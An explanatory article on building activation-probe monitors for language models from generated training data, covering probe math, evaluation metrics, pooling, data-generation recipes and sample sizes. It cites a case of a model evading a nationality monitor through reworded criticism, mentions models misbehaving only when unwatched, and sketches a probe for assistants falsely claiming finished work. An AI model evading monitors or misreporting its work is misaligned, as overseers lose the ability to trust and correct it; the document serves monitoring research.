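# Training activation probes with synthetic data and weak labels

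## Activation probes and the shortage of labelled examples

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and estimates whether the text the model is processing has some property. The text might ask for help with a cyberattack, describe a situation in which bad advice could injure someone, or be a dishonest reply by the model itself. Probes began as a research tool for studying what neural networks represent, but AI companies now also use them to monitor live conversations. For example, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google's use of probes against cyber-misuse of its Gemini models.

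A probe learns from labelled examples, which are texts marked as having or lacking the property it should detect. These examples are scarce for the properties developers most want to catch, so developers usually have another language model write them. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) describes the training data for monitoring probes as "almost always synthetic".

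### From activations to a probability

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector with information from the tokens before it, so the vector for "shot" differs between a conversation about photography and one about a murder. These vectors are the model's activations. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 80 layers, each vector holds 8,192 numbers. A probe usually reads a single layer, often near the middle of the stack. It does not change the model whose activations it reads, which is called the probed model.

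The most common probe is linear. If x is an activation vector, the probe consists of a weight vector w of the same length and a single number b, and it computes

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The dot product w·x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. The sigmoid function σ then maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far x lies along it.

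Logistic regression finds w and b. Each training example has a label y, which is 1 for a positive (the property is present) and 0 for a negative, and it adds this cross-entropy loss to the total:

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

A positive example with p = 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one with p = 0.1 adds about 2.30. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the total. Google's probes are trained with this loss, as are the probes Anthropic researchers built to catch requests about biological weapons (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*).

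A simpler method skips the optimisation and sets the direction to the average activation of the positives minus that of the negatives, θ = μ₊ − μ₋. It scores a new text as σ(θ·x). *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) describes both this method and a refined version that multiplies θ by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix. This gives less weight to directions in which activations vary widely regardless of class.

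Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two positive texts sit at (3, 2) and (5, 4), with mean (4, 3), and two negative texts sit at (1, 2) and (1, 0), with mean (1, 1). The difference of means is θ = (3, 2). θ·x is 13 and 23 for the positives and 7 and 3 for the negatives. Halfway between the two means, θ·x is 11.5, so b = −11.5 is a natural choice for the cut-off. A new text at (2, 3) has θ·x = 12, so its score is θ·x + b = 0.5 and the probe classifies it as weakly positive, with p = σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62.

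Logistic regression is closely related to the difference of means, θ. If training starts from w = 0 with equal numbers of positives and negatives, the first step of gradient descent is exactly in the direction of θ. Later steps change direction because the gradient weights each example by its remaining error, y − p, so examples near the boundary come to dominate.

Real activations have many more dimensions than this toy case, which matters a great deal for synthetic data. With 8,192 numbers per vector and a few hundred examples, some direction will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are arbitrary. Practitioners therefore penalize large weights or stop training early. They also don't treat a perfect score on the training set as evidence of a good probe, because the direction may have picked up a shortcut, such as a word or style that happens to divide the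 training classes.

### AUROC and recall at a fixed false positive rate

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure in work on probes. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, three positives with scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and four negatives with scores 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 form twelve pairs. The positive at 0.9 scores higher than all four negatives, the one at 0.7 higher than three and the one at 0.4 higher than two, so the AUROC is 9/12 = 0.75.

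A working monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Recall at a fixed false positive rate is the share of positives that score above the threshold when it is set so that a fixed share of negatives also score above it. In the same example, a false positive rate of 25% means one false alarm among the four negatives. A threshold of 0.6 gives that rate and flags two of the three positives, for a recall of 67%. Allowing no false alarms requires a threshold above 0.8, which lowers recall to 33%.

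Two probes can have the same AUROC but very different recall at a low false positive rate. A probe that ranks 90% of positives above every negative and the other 10% below every negative has an AUROC of 0.9 and a recall of 90% at a 1% false positive rate. A probe that ranks every positive above 90% of the negatives but below the other 10% also has an AUROC of 0.9, but its recall at that rate is zero. Less extreme gaps occur in practice. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), the probes' mean AUROC exceeded 0.91, yet the best probe caught only 43% of positives at a 1% false positive rate. The best prompted or fine-tuned language model caught 55% on the same task.

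Even a 1% false positive rate produces many false alarms when positives are rare. If 100 of a million conversations are positive, a probe with 43% recall at that rate flags 43 of them along with about 10,000 negative ones. This is why Cunningham and colleagues rejected ordinary AUROC for their monitors. They measured the area under the curve only for false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale. They used a range because recall at any single rate was too noisy.

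### Pooling over tokens

A linear probe takes one vector, but a conversation yields one vector per token, so we need a rule for combining the vectors, or their scores, into a single score. Suppose a text has four tokens whose scores w·x + b are −3, −3, 5 and −3, so that only the third token is alarming. Whether the probe flags the text depends on the rule.

| Pooling rule | How it works | Score | p |
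|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average over all tokens | −1 | 0.27 |
| Maximum | Highest-scoring token | 5 | 0.99 |
| Last token | Final token only | −3 | 0.05 |
| Attention | Weighted average, here with weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1 | 2.6 | 0.93 |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. It computes q·x for each token's vector x, where q is a second learned vector, and applies the softmax function to make the results positive and sum to 1. The second vector doubles the number of parameters. Last-token pooling uses only the last token's vector, but that vector can carry information from all the earlier tokens.

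No pooling rule works best everywhere. McKenzie and colleagues found that attention pooling did slightly better than the mean on their development data, while the last token did consistently badly. But Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, found that a version of the mean did much worse than the last token on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

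Choosing between the mean and the maximum token score is harder for long prompts, because the mean dilutes a short dangerous passage while the maximum gives every extra token another chance to set off a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues compromised by training on the mean and, at test time, taking the maximum of a moving average of token scores. On very long prompts, Kramár and colleagues found that the mean missed 99% of attacks and the maximum of the moving average missed under 2%, but the false alarm rate on ordinary long prompts rose from 0.5% with the mean to nearly 14% with the moving average.

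Pooling can also change recall much more than it changes AUROC. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) reports similar AUROCs for mean and last-token probes for harmful responses, 0.982 and 0.972. With thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate, however, the mean probe detected 90% of harmful responses and the last-token probe 74%. Part of this gap comes from the mean probe's looser threshold, since the actual false positive rates were 3.9% for the mean probe and 2.5% for the last-token probe. Both rates exceeded 1% because Guan and colleagues had only 51 safe responses for setting the thresholds, and one false positive in 51 is already a rate of about 2%.

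### Why probes are cheap

The probed model already computes activations to answer the user. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says they are normally "used, then discarded". A probe reuses them, so the only extra computation is the probe's own. For Llama-3.3-70B, McKenzie and colleagues estimate this at 16,384 operations per token for an attention probe. A separate monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, roughly a million times as many. In the illustrative figures of Cunningham and colleagues, a probe adds 0.1% to the compute needed to run the main model, compared with 25% for a separate classifier of the size they considered strong.

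The saving depends on probing the same model that talks to the user. If a company monitors model A with a probe trained on model B, it also has to run every conversation through B, and Guan and colleagues point out that this removes the saving.

The main reason to use probes is that they need little compute, rather than that they give any special insight into the model. Guan and colleagues found a specialised text classifier more accurate than all of their probes, with an AUROC of 0.996 against 0.982 for the best probe. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors that had the activations from the original run with monitors that saw the same conversation reworded, reformatted or placed under a new system prompt. The original activations added at most 0.014 AUROC over the best alternative. These monitors were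 trained adapters, which are more powerful than linear probes, so the figure may be different for linear probes. Developers therefore tend to use a probe as a first filter that passes suspicious conversations to a slower, more accurate classifier. Anthropic estimates that its whole two-stage system adds about 1% to compute.

### Why labelled examples are scarce

Training a probe takes little data by the standards of machine learning. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) puts the number at a few hundred labelled examples, though even that many can be hard to get.

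The most obvious obstacle is that positive examples are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is positive, a team reading conversations at random must read about two million to find 200 positives. Tyagi and Heimersheim expect misbehaviour by the models themselves to be rarer still, either because safety training mostly works or because a deceptive model misbehaves only when it is unlikely to get caught. Negative examples are plentiful, since almost all of the two million conversations are negative.

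Privacy further limits the supply of examples, because users' conversations can contain names, work secrets and details of health problems. Kramár and colleagues used Google's own traffic with personal information removed, but most outside researchers have no such traffic.

Someone then has to label the examples, and for many properties that person must be a specialist. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short attack prompts for the Gemini probes, as well as the innocent security questions that resemble attacks. Tillman and Mossing used OpenAI's expert-labelled moderation set, which has 2,610 passages. Their test set, a fifth of those passages, contained 149 cases of harassment.

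Even experts may be unable to label examples of deception reliably. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest. In one of their cases, a model was rewarded in training for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model came to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. This could be a plan to conceal something, but it could equally be a reflex learned in training, with no intent behind it. The transcript alone does not show which, so even a reader with unlimited time could not be sure of the correct label.

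A new policy raises a different problem, because the company adopting it has no past conversations labelled according to it. For example, Anthropic's rules for Claude allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making certain controlled chemicals. A written rule like this is enough, however, to instruct a language model to produce examples of both permitted and forbidden requests.

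### What "synthetic data" can mean

A labelled example has up to three parts: a prompt, a response and a label. A model can supply any of them while people supply the others, and "synthetic data" can refer to any of these combinations.

| Data set | Prompt | Response | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attack prompts, Kramár and colleagues | Selected by cybersecurity experts | None | The same experts |
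| Factual questions, Tillman and Mossing | An existing benchmark | The probed model | A language model with the answer key |
| Training set, McKenzie and colleagues | GPT-4o | None | GPT-4o |
| Test sets, McKenzie and colleagues | Mostly people | Varies | GPT-4o |
| Training sets, Checkervarty | A generator | The same generator | The class that the generator had orders to write |

A generator is a language model that writes training examples, and a judge model is one that labels them. The risk with generated prompts is that real users write differently. Their messages may be longer and messier, or concern situations that nobody thought to ask the generator for. The standard of comparison is deployment data, which is text from the real use in which a probe will run.

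Model-written responses are fairly realistic, because a model writes every reply in deployment. It matters more which model wrote them. If the probed model wrote the response, the activations are those of a model composing an answer. If another model wrote it, the developer feeds the finished text to the probed model, and the activations are those of a model reading another model's text. This may matter less for a probe for spam, which is a property of the text, than for one for dishonesty, which is a property of the speaker. For their honesty probes, Tyagi and Heimersheim used answers that the probed model itself had given under pressure to lie.

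A weak label is one that is easy to produce but sometimes wrong, such as a label from a judge model, a simple rule or the generator's instructions. Genuine text can have weak labels too. The test sets of McKenzie and colleagues consist mostly of human writing, but GPT-4o decided which conversations counted as high-stakes, as it had for the training set. A high score on them therefore shows that the probe works on real writing, but the probe may have learned GPT-4o's particular idea of high stakes to some extent. McKenzie and colleagues raised this possibility and had people label a subset. Their labels agreed substantially with GPT-4o's, sometimes more than they agreed with each other.

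## Generating training examples with a language model

The simplest way to get synthetic training data is to prompt a language model for a few hundred texts that have the property and a few hundred that lack it. McKenzie and colleagues first tried this when building the training set for their high-stakes probe. The results were poor because GPT-4o kept marking each class with the same few words, which a probe could use as a shortcut. The team therefore split the work into stages. GPT-4o generated situations, wrote messages that people in those situations might send, and then scored the messages so that the team could discard doubtful ones.

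A full version of the procedure has eight steps:

1. Define the property and decide its borderline cases.
2. List the kinds of conversation in which it can occur.
3. Generate specific situations of each kind.
4. Turn the situations into messages or conversations.
5. Vary features that have nothing to do with the property, such as tone and length.
6. Match positives with negatives that closely resemble them.
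7. Filter out examples with doubtful labels or telltale words.
8. Remove duplicates.

### Why simple prompts give repetitive data

Language models repeat themselves far more than a group of human writers would. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which language models, given only the prompt "write a story", put a lighthouse in half of 20,000 stories. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) attributes this kind of repetition to a lack of memory between batches. Each request starts afresh, so the model returns to its most probable outputs.

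If generated examples are repetitive, 500 of them may hold only as much information as 100 varied ones. Repetition can also create a shortcut. For example, if most of the positives are set in hospitals and most of the negatives in kitchens, a probe can score well by detecting hospitals instead of the intended concept.

Researchers in text classification ran into this problem before probes became common monitors. In *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to write training data for topic classifiers. Simple prompts specified only the class, as in a request for a *New York Times* article about the federal budget. "Attributed" prompts also specified a subtopic, length, writing style and location, each drawn at random from a list. ChatGPT suggested the attributes and their values, and people picked the best ones. The team then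 used ChatGPT to check the subtopics for overlap and removed any that also fitted a similar class.

The table shows the accuracy of classifiers trained on each type of data and tested on real texts.

| Data set | Simple prompt | Attributed prompt | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* articles | 75.5% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| Amazon reviews | 57.3% | 66.1% | 82.2% |
| Reddit posts | 53.5% | 63.3% | 84.2% |
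| StackExchange questions | 42.9% | 49.0% | 67.6% |

Classifiers trained on data from attributed prompts matched those trained on data from simple prompts, at 5% of the querying cost. Variety itself seems to have caused much of the gain. When Yu and colleagues fixed each attribute at the value that had worked best on its own, the classifiers did significantly worse than with random values. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, barely improved results from the simple prompt.

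The simple prompts also skewed the content. An automatic classifier placed 68% of the simple-prompt news articles in North America and 0.7% in Africa. Attributes corrected that imbalance, but the vocabulary was still much smaller than in real writing. The attributed news articles used about 21,400 distinct words, compared with 20,600 in the simple-prompt articles and 70,800 in the same number of real articles. These results come from a 2023 model and from classifiers that read text rather than activations, so the exact gains may not carry over to probes.

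### Defining the property and listing the kinds

A definition must first specify which part of a conversation the property applies to. McKenzie and colleagues use "high-stakes" to describe a whole situation in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. Checkervarty's study uses "harmful" to describe only the assistant's reply, so a polite refusal to explain how to run a scam is a negative even though the request is alarming. The request and the reply are easy to mix up. Claude Opus 5 audited labels in one of Checkervarty's test sets for harmful replies and rejected about a sixth of them, mostly because those labels described the user's request instead.

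The prompt also has to define what counts as an instance of the concept. McKenzie and colleagues listed 17 types of impact, including financial consequences, loss of reputation, permanent harm and "overtrust in automated authority". Each request to GPT-4o named one of them as the factor that should make the situation high- or low-stakes. The list makes a vague idea specific enough to generate examples from, but the training set may contain no examples of a type of harm that isn't listed.

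The kinds of conversation need similar care, because the same property can look very different in different settings. Checkervarty listed four kinds for high-stakes situations: chats with a general assistant, clinical documents, dialogues between doctors and patients, and requests to an AI agent that can operate other software. The description of each kind covers both classes. For example, asking the agent to issue a tornado warning is high-stakes, and asking it to look up last year's energy consumption is low-stakes. Without the low-stakes part of the description, a generator might write only high-stakes agent conversations and draw all its low-stakes examples from casual chat.

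### From situations to messages

McKenzie and colleagues prompted a language model to write pairs of situations of similar length, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. Each prompt included a topic, a user role and a type of impact. They used more than 40 topics, from pets to military espionage, and 14 roles.

In one pair, the topic was the environment, the roles were teachers and students, and the impact was permanent harm. In GPT-4o's high-stakes situation, a teacher and a class found dead fish on a beach and traced them to a chemical plant discharging untreated waste. In the low-stakes one, a teacher's composting project was losing momentum because students had stopped bringing scraps.

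GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, using a second prompt that specified a style, tone, language and length. The prompt required the two messages to be "as similar as possible while staying true to their respective situations". GPT-4o could answer "refuse" if the request made no sense, which could happen because a program combined the attributes at random. For the beach and the compost, the prompt specified questions in English from a user who sounds vulnerable. The high-stakes question is how a coastal community can gather evidence against the plant before the damage becomes irreversible. The low-stakes question is from an anxious teacher who wants to revive the students' enthusiasm.

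Generating both the high-stakes and the low-stakes message with the same settings prevents a probe from using tone, language or length to tell the classes apart. If only high-stakes messages were angry, for example, a probe could learn to detect anger instead of high stakes. The data set includes angry low-stakes messages, such as a complaint about a group that cannot decide where to eat dinner while everyone "waits in agony".

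The finished training set has 8,000 messages. English accounts for 61%, and Hindi, German and French make up the rest in nearly equal parts. The target length is about 20 words for 37% of the messages and about 200 words for 13%.

As a check, McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on one variation at a time, such as a single language or tone, and tested them on the others. None of these attributes significantly affected accuracy. This suggests that the probed model, Llama-3.3-70B, already represented stakes similarly across languages and tones, so varying the training messages may have been less necessary than it seemed. But GPT-4o wrote both the training and test messages in this check, and real users differ in ways that four tones do not capture.

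*What are They Thinking?* (2026) controls the form of the examples more tightly. It gives the definition of a concept to two copies of the same model, one to write positive examples and one to write negative ones, and changes the context every five examples. It also uses 30,000 templates, reusable for any concept, so that sentence structure does not reveal the label.

### Pairing positives with close negatives

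Two messages with the same tone and length can still differ in many other ways. The pair about the beach and the compost differs in topic, vocabulary and setting, as well as in stakes. A strict contrast pair changes only the target property, as in a request to transfer $40,000 to a new account and the same request for $40. Strict pairs remove more shortcuts, but they are harder to write, and the small edits can themselves form a pattern. With pairs like this one, a probe could learn to detect large numbers instead of high stakes.

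Small edits suit only some properties. *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark for pooling rules, has 17 concepts, and it uses paired rewrites for those carried by a few local words and independently collected texts for those carried by the whole text. A probe trained on independent texts may learn to recognise where each text came from, so nearly every concept has to span at least three source domains.

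Close negatives, often called hard negatives, resemble positives on the surface. Kramár and colleagues used innocent security questions as close negatives. A generator can produce similar examples if the prompt names a neighbouring concept. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in language models, finds concepts that are related in meaning but should not trigger the detector, and has a model write about them. It uses these texts only for testing. For monitoring probes, it seems wiser to include close negatives in training too, because deployment traffic will contain many of them.

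Generated negatives can be too uniform. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) studied this in document search, where a system learns to reject passages that look relevant but are not. The generated passages were much less diverse than real ones. The bad generated passages clustered apart from all real text and often followed visible templates. A probe has the same risk if its negatives share a recognisable pattern that its positives lack.

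### Filtering, and what the 88.9% figure warns of

After generation, GPT-4o rated each message's stakes and its own confidence in that rating, both from 1 to 10. McKenzie and colleagues dropped messages with stakes scores of 4 to 7 or confidence below 8. The remaining messages scored 1 to 3 (low-stakes) or 8 to 10 (high-stakes). One discarded message argued for disclosing an error because honesty matters more than hollow achievements, but gave no hint of what the error was or whom it affected.

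Filtering with a judge model removes many wrong labels, depending on the judge's accuracy, but it also removes borderline cases. Training on the remaining clear examples puts the probe's boundary somewhere in the gap between the classes, without any data on how to classify moderately risky conversations.

The team next filtered the messages for telltale words. They trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only how often each word occurs in a text, then inspected the words it relied on most and removed messages that contained the most misleading ones. Even so, the classifier reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data. Its strongest signs of high stakes included "safety", "crisis", "crucial" and "emergency", while "minor", "minimal", "delightful" and "whiskers" pointed to low stakes.

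Word counts alone classify 88.9% of the 8,000 messages correctly, or about 7,100. A probe that learned only vocabulary would get about 900 wrong, so training does little to make it learn anything else. A high score on held-out synthetic messages is weak evidence that the probe has learned more, because the same words predict the labels there too.

The ideal figure is above 50%, because people in a crisis tend to mention the crisis, which makes some of these words legitimate evidence, and because a classifier with thousands of word weights can memorise some of its training data. The worrying words are those that would not separate the classes in real traffic. For example, "whiskers" presumably marks low stakes only because GPT-4o put pets in so many of its harmless scenes.

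McKenzie and colleagues found that the probe had learned some of these habits. It flagged a message about leaving through "emergency exit doors" with a food delivery, and stopped flagging it once they deleted the word "emergency". Phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the scores of serious situations. But the probe did far better on outside test sets than a classifier based on word statistics, so it had learned more than vocabulary.

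Probes can depend much more on form when the classes are not matched. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on harmful requests from one public data set and harmless ones from another. Accuracy on held-out examples exceeded 98%, but a simple classifier based on words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% too. The team then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request and keep its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the new requests as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased these requests for two of the data sets, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had learned how harmful requests in those data sets were phrased. On harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process, their false positive rates were 40% to 80%.

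Filtering by words may not fix the problem. Checkervarty took 43 generated datasets, removed the examples that a bag-of-words classifier separated most easily, and retrained the probes. AUROC changed by an average of −0.0001, with an uncertainty of 0.0024. These datasets came from attempts to fool existing probes, so they may already have contained fewer words that gave away the label. Still, the result suggests using the bag-of-words classifier mainly as a diagnostic. If it shows that mentions of pets predict low stakes, generating some emergencies that involve pets is a better remedy than removing examples.

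### Removing duplicates

Tyagi and Heimersheim read through their generated spam messages and found that some were highly similar. Near-copies waste part of the budget. They also inflate validation scores when one copy is in the training set and another is in the validation set, because the probe is then tested on a text nearly identical to one it was trained on. The split should therefore keep similar texts on the same side, including both messages from a situation pair in a data set built like that of McKenzie and colleagues.

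Comparing texts word for word catches only exact copies. Finding near-copies requires a measure of similarity, such as the share of short phrases two texts have in common or the distance between their embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. Avoiding duplicates during generation takes less work than finding them afterward. Checkervarty's prompts include 25 opening phrases from earlier examples, with an instruction to avoid them. Checkervarty also compared every generated set with the test data and found no exact or near-duplicates. This check matters because a generator may have been trained on public test sets and may reproduce examples from them.

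### How much to tell the generator

A developer who knows something about the traffic a probe will monitor can describe it in the prompt. Checkervarty measured how much this helps for probes that detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instruction. The general prompt contained a definition of the class, one handwritten example, and a request for new and diverse conversations. The detailed prompt added a paragraph on the kinds of conversation in the test sets, and each request was for examples of a single kind. Four generators wrote 600 examples per property with each prompt. The probes read activations from Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google.

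The table gives the mean AUROC with 590 training examples, first for the general prompt and then for the detailed one.

| Generator | High-stakes | Harmful reply | Follows instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.842 → 0.948 | 0.891 → 0.857 | 0.712 → 0.879 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.900 → 0.928 | 0.894 → 0.907 | 0.789 → 0.932 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.878 → 0.926 | 0.871 → 0.896 | 0.665 → 0.841 |
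| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0.887 → 0.931 | 0.892 → 0.905 | 0.680 → 0.710 |

Adding detail to the prompt helped most where the general prompt did worst. A reply can fail to follow an instruction in many unrelated ways, such as refusing a harmless question, answering the previous question again or contradicting a document the user supplied. A generator given only the definition is unlikely to produce examples of all of these. Detail helped little for harmful replies, and it made results worse when Llama-3.3-70B was the generator.

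Most developers should probably expect smaller gains than these. Checkervarty wrote the detailed prompts with full knowledge of how the test sets had been built, and included a numbered kind of example for each set. A team that has to guess what its users will do could leave out a kind or describe it wrongly.

A good description can be short. Checkervarty also wrote a prompt for each of the 14 test sets with one sentence describing the situation and one describing each class. With 540 examples, these prompts came within 0.03 AUROC of the detailed prompt on eight test sets and beat it on two. On the other four, they scored lower by a wider margin, up to 0.23, because the sentences left out some feature of the text's form that the label depended on.

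Prompts based on the same test set can produce probes that perform very differently. Claude Opus 5 read the files of six test sets and wrote five prompts of about 500 words for each. One prompt reproduced the test set faithfully, and the other four deliberately changed features such as the subject area or conversation length. The resulting probes differed by between 0.01 and 0.23 AUROC, depending on the test set. The scores of the best prompts are optimistic because Claude had read the test conversations. *Few-shot LLM Synthetic Data with Distribution Matching* (2025) offers a more systematic version of this approach, descended from attribute prompting. A model summarises the topics, writing styles and language habits of a few real examples, then generates new texts to match.

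### Which generator to use

No single generator was best in all of Checkervarty's experiments. With detailed prompts, Llama-3.3-70B gave the best results for high-stakes situations and the worst for harmful replies. The ranking also changed with the number of examples. For instruction-following, DeepSeek-V4-Pro led with 590 examples but trailed Llama-3.3-70B by 0.08 AUROC with 80. A developer should therefore compare generators on the property the probe is meant to detect, using the number of examples planned for training.

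Mixing generators can add variety, and it worked well for high-stakes situations. With 50 examples per generator, all written from general prompts, the mean AUROC rose from 0.838 for one generator to 0.939 for all four combined. The combined set is four times as large, but size cannot explain the whole gain, since no single generator exceeded 0.900 with the general prompt even at 590 examples. Mixing made almost no difference for harmful replies, and it hurt results for instruction-following, where the mixture did worse than Llama-3.3-70B alone on four of the six test sets.

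The choice of generator may matter less when the generator writes only the instructions that elicit a behaviour. The probed model then writes the responses itself, so the generator's style has less influence on the activations. *PERSONA* (2026), which steers the personality of language models, used several models to write prompts that encourage or suppress a trait, and the method remained effective with small open-weight generators.

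### Contrast pairs from opposite instructions

For properties of the model's own behaviour, such as honesty, developers can generate examples with much less effort by giving the model the same text twice, under opposite instructions. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version based on a design by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. This version starts from 306 facts. A system prompt states that the assistant is either honest or deceptive, a user asks for a fact, and the assistant's reply states it without the last five words, so that the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely.

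The probe trains only on the tokens of the unfinished reply. If it also trained on the system prompt, it could separate the classes by the words "honest" and "deceptive". The words of the reply are identical in both versions, so any difference in their activations must come from the instruction. But the probe may still learn to detect that the model has been told to deceive, and those activations may differ from the ones produced when a model deceives without being told to.

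*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes, one of which was trained on a single pair, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered with "yes" and with "no". With so few examples, a probe's performance depends heavily on their wording. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the performance of deception probes. A single probe for all types of deception improved AUROC by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type after seeing the results improved it by 0.108. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should decide which type of deception they are worried about and train a probe for it.

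A more demanding version has the model respond under the instructions, then checks whether it followed them. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the characters that language models can adopt, used a model to write five pairs of opposed system prompts for each of 240 traits. Another model scored the responses from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait. The study kept a trait only if at least ten pairs of responses differed by 50 points or more. This check catches cases where the model ignored its instructions, which a method based on fixed text cannot do.

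### Small concepts combined by rules

These recipes all train a probe for the whole property. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) instead splits each property into small concepts called cognitive elements. Its 23 elements include threatening someone, telling someone to click on something, and discussing taxes. GPT-4.1 wrote about 300 short examples of each element, such as "You will regret this unless you pay me" for threatening someone.

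Rules then combine the elements with AND, OR and NOT. The rule for a tax scam requires a threat and the topic of taxation, though not necessarily in the same sentence. The rule for phishing requires the model to be creating content and doing at least one of the following: telling someone to click on something, telling someone to hand something over, or dealing with personal information. A developer can write a new rule from existing elements without generating any more data.

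Rozenfeld and colleagues got weak results when they fed the example sentences to the probed model, so they asked the model to "think about" the element while revising each sentence. They recorded the activations as the model wrote its revision. This made the elements easier to classify, but it meant training the probe on activations from a situation that will not occur in deployment.

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested the system on generated conversations covering nine types of misuse and, for each type, 500 harmless conversations on related subjects. The detector was a small neural network, more powerful than a linear probe. On average it reached an AUROC of 0.99, and its false positive rate rounded to zero. A classifier trained directly on conversations of each misuse type reached 0.97 and had a false positive rate of 7%, rising to 35% for phishing.

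That comparison favours the rules for a reason unrelated to small concepts. The direct classifier was trained only on misuse, with no harmless conversations to show where each category ends. GAVEL had no harmless examples either, but a rule that requires two elements at once is stricter. The experiment does not show whether rules would beat a direct probe trained with harmless conversations that closely resemble misuse. On ordinary conversations from two public data sets, GAVEL's false positive rates were 8.8% and 0.8%. A rate of 8.8% would be too high for monitoring rare misuse.

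GAVEL's strength is its flexibility, but someone has to choose the right elements. Elements that are too narrow make the rules long and leave gaps, while elements that are too broad bring back false alarms. Rozenfeld and colleagues recommend starting from one concrete misuse, such as automating a particular phone scam, and defining only the few elements needed to recognise it.

### A specification for a new probe

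Suppose a developer wants a probe that detects when an AI assistant falsely tells a user it has completed a task.

A reply is positive if it says the assistant has completed an action but the conversation shows the action is incomplete. The label does not depend on intent. This avoids the problem Smith, Chughtai and Nanda raised, that a transcript often cannot show whether a model meant to deceive.

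In borderline cases, a promise to do something later is labeled negative, and claiming to have finished a whole task after finishing only part of it is labeled positive. If the conversation contains no evidence either way, the developer discards the example.

**Kinds and contrast pairs.** The table gives one pair for each of four kinds. The assistant's claim is the same in both versions.

| Kind | Claim | Positive: what the conversation shows | Negative: what the conversation shows |
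|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | "The full test suite passes." | 212 of 340 tests ran, all passed | 340 of 340 tests ran, all passed |
| Making bookings | "Your appointment is now on Tuesday at three." | Slot held, confirmation pending | Slot held, confirmation received |
| Reading documents | "I checked all three contracts." | The assistant opened contracts A, B and B | The assistant opened contracts A, B and C |
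| Editing text | "All five prices are now in euros." | Four prices in euros, one in dollars | Five prices in euros |

Every positive in these pairs contains unfinished work, so a probe could learn to detect unfinished work without using the claim. A word-count classifier would partly expose this flaw. The fix is to add a second negative to each pair, with the same unfinished work but an honest reply, such as "212 of the 340 tests ran before time ran out." The probe then has to use both the claim and the evidence to get every label right.

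The developer would next have a language model write many situations of each kind, randomly varying the task, tone, language, length and log format but keeping them the same across every version of a situation. A judge model that has not seen the intended labels would score the results, and the developer would drop doubtful examples and near-copies. The set may need to be fairly large, since Checkervarty's instruction-following probes, which also had to compare a reply with what came before it, needed several times as many examples as the other probes.

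## How many generated examples a probe needs

Some probes stop improving after about a hundred generated examples, and at least one was still improving after a million labels. The number of examples a probe needs depends mostly on what it has to detect and how precisely. Checkervarty ran the most systematic study of generated data, measuring how quickly probes learn to recognise high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instruction.

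### Learning curves for three properties

A learning curve shows how a probe's accuracy changes as its training set grows. Checkervarty trained probes on between 10 and 590 generated examples, half of them positive, and usually averaged the results of eight random draws at each size. The examples came from the four generators compared earlier, with the same prompts. The linear probes scored each token from its activations at layer 32 of Gemma-3-27B and combined the scores in a softmax-weighted average.

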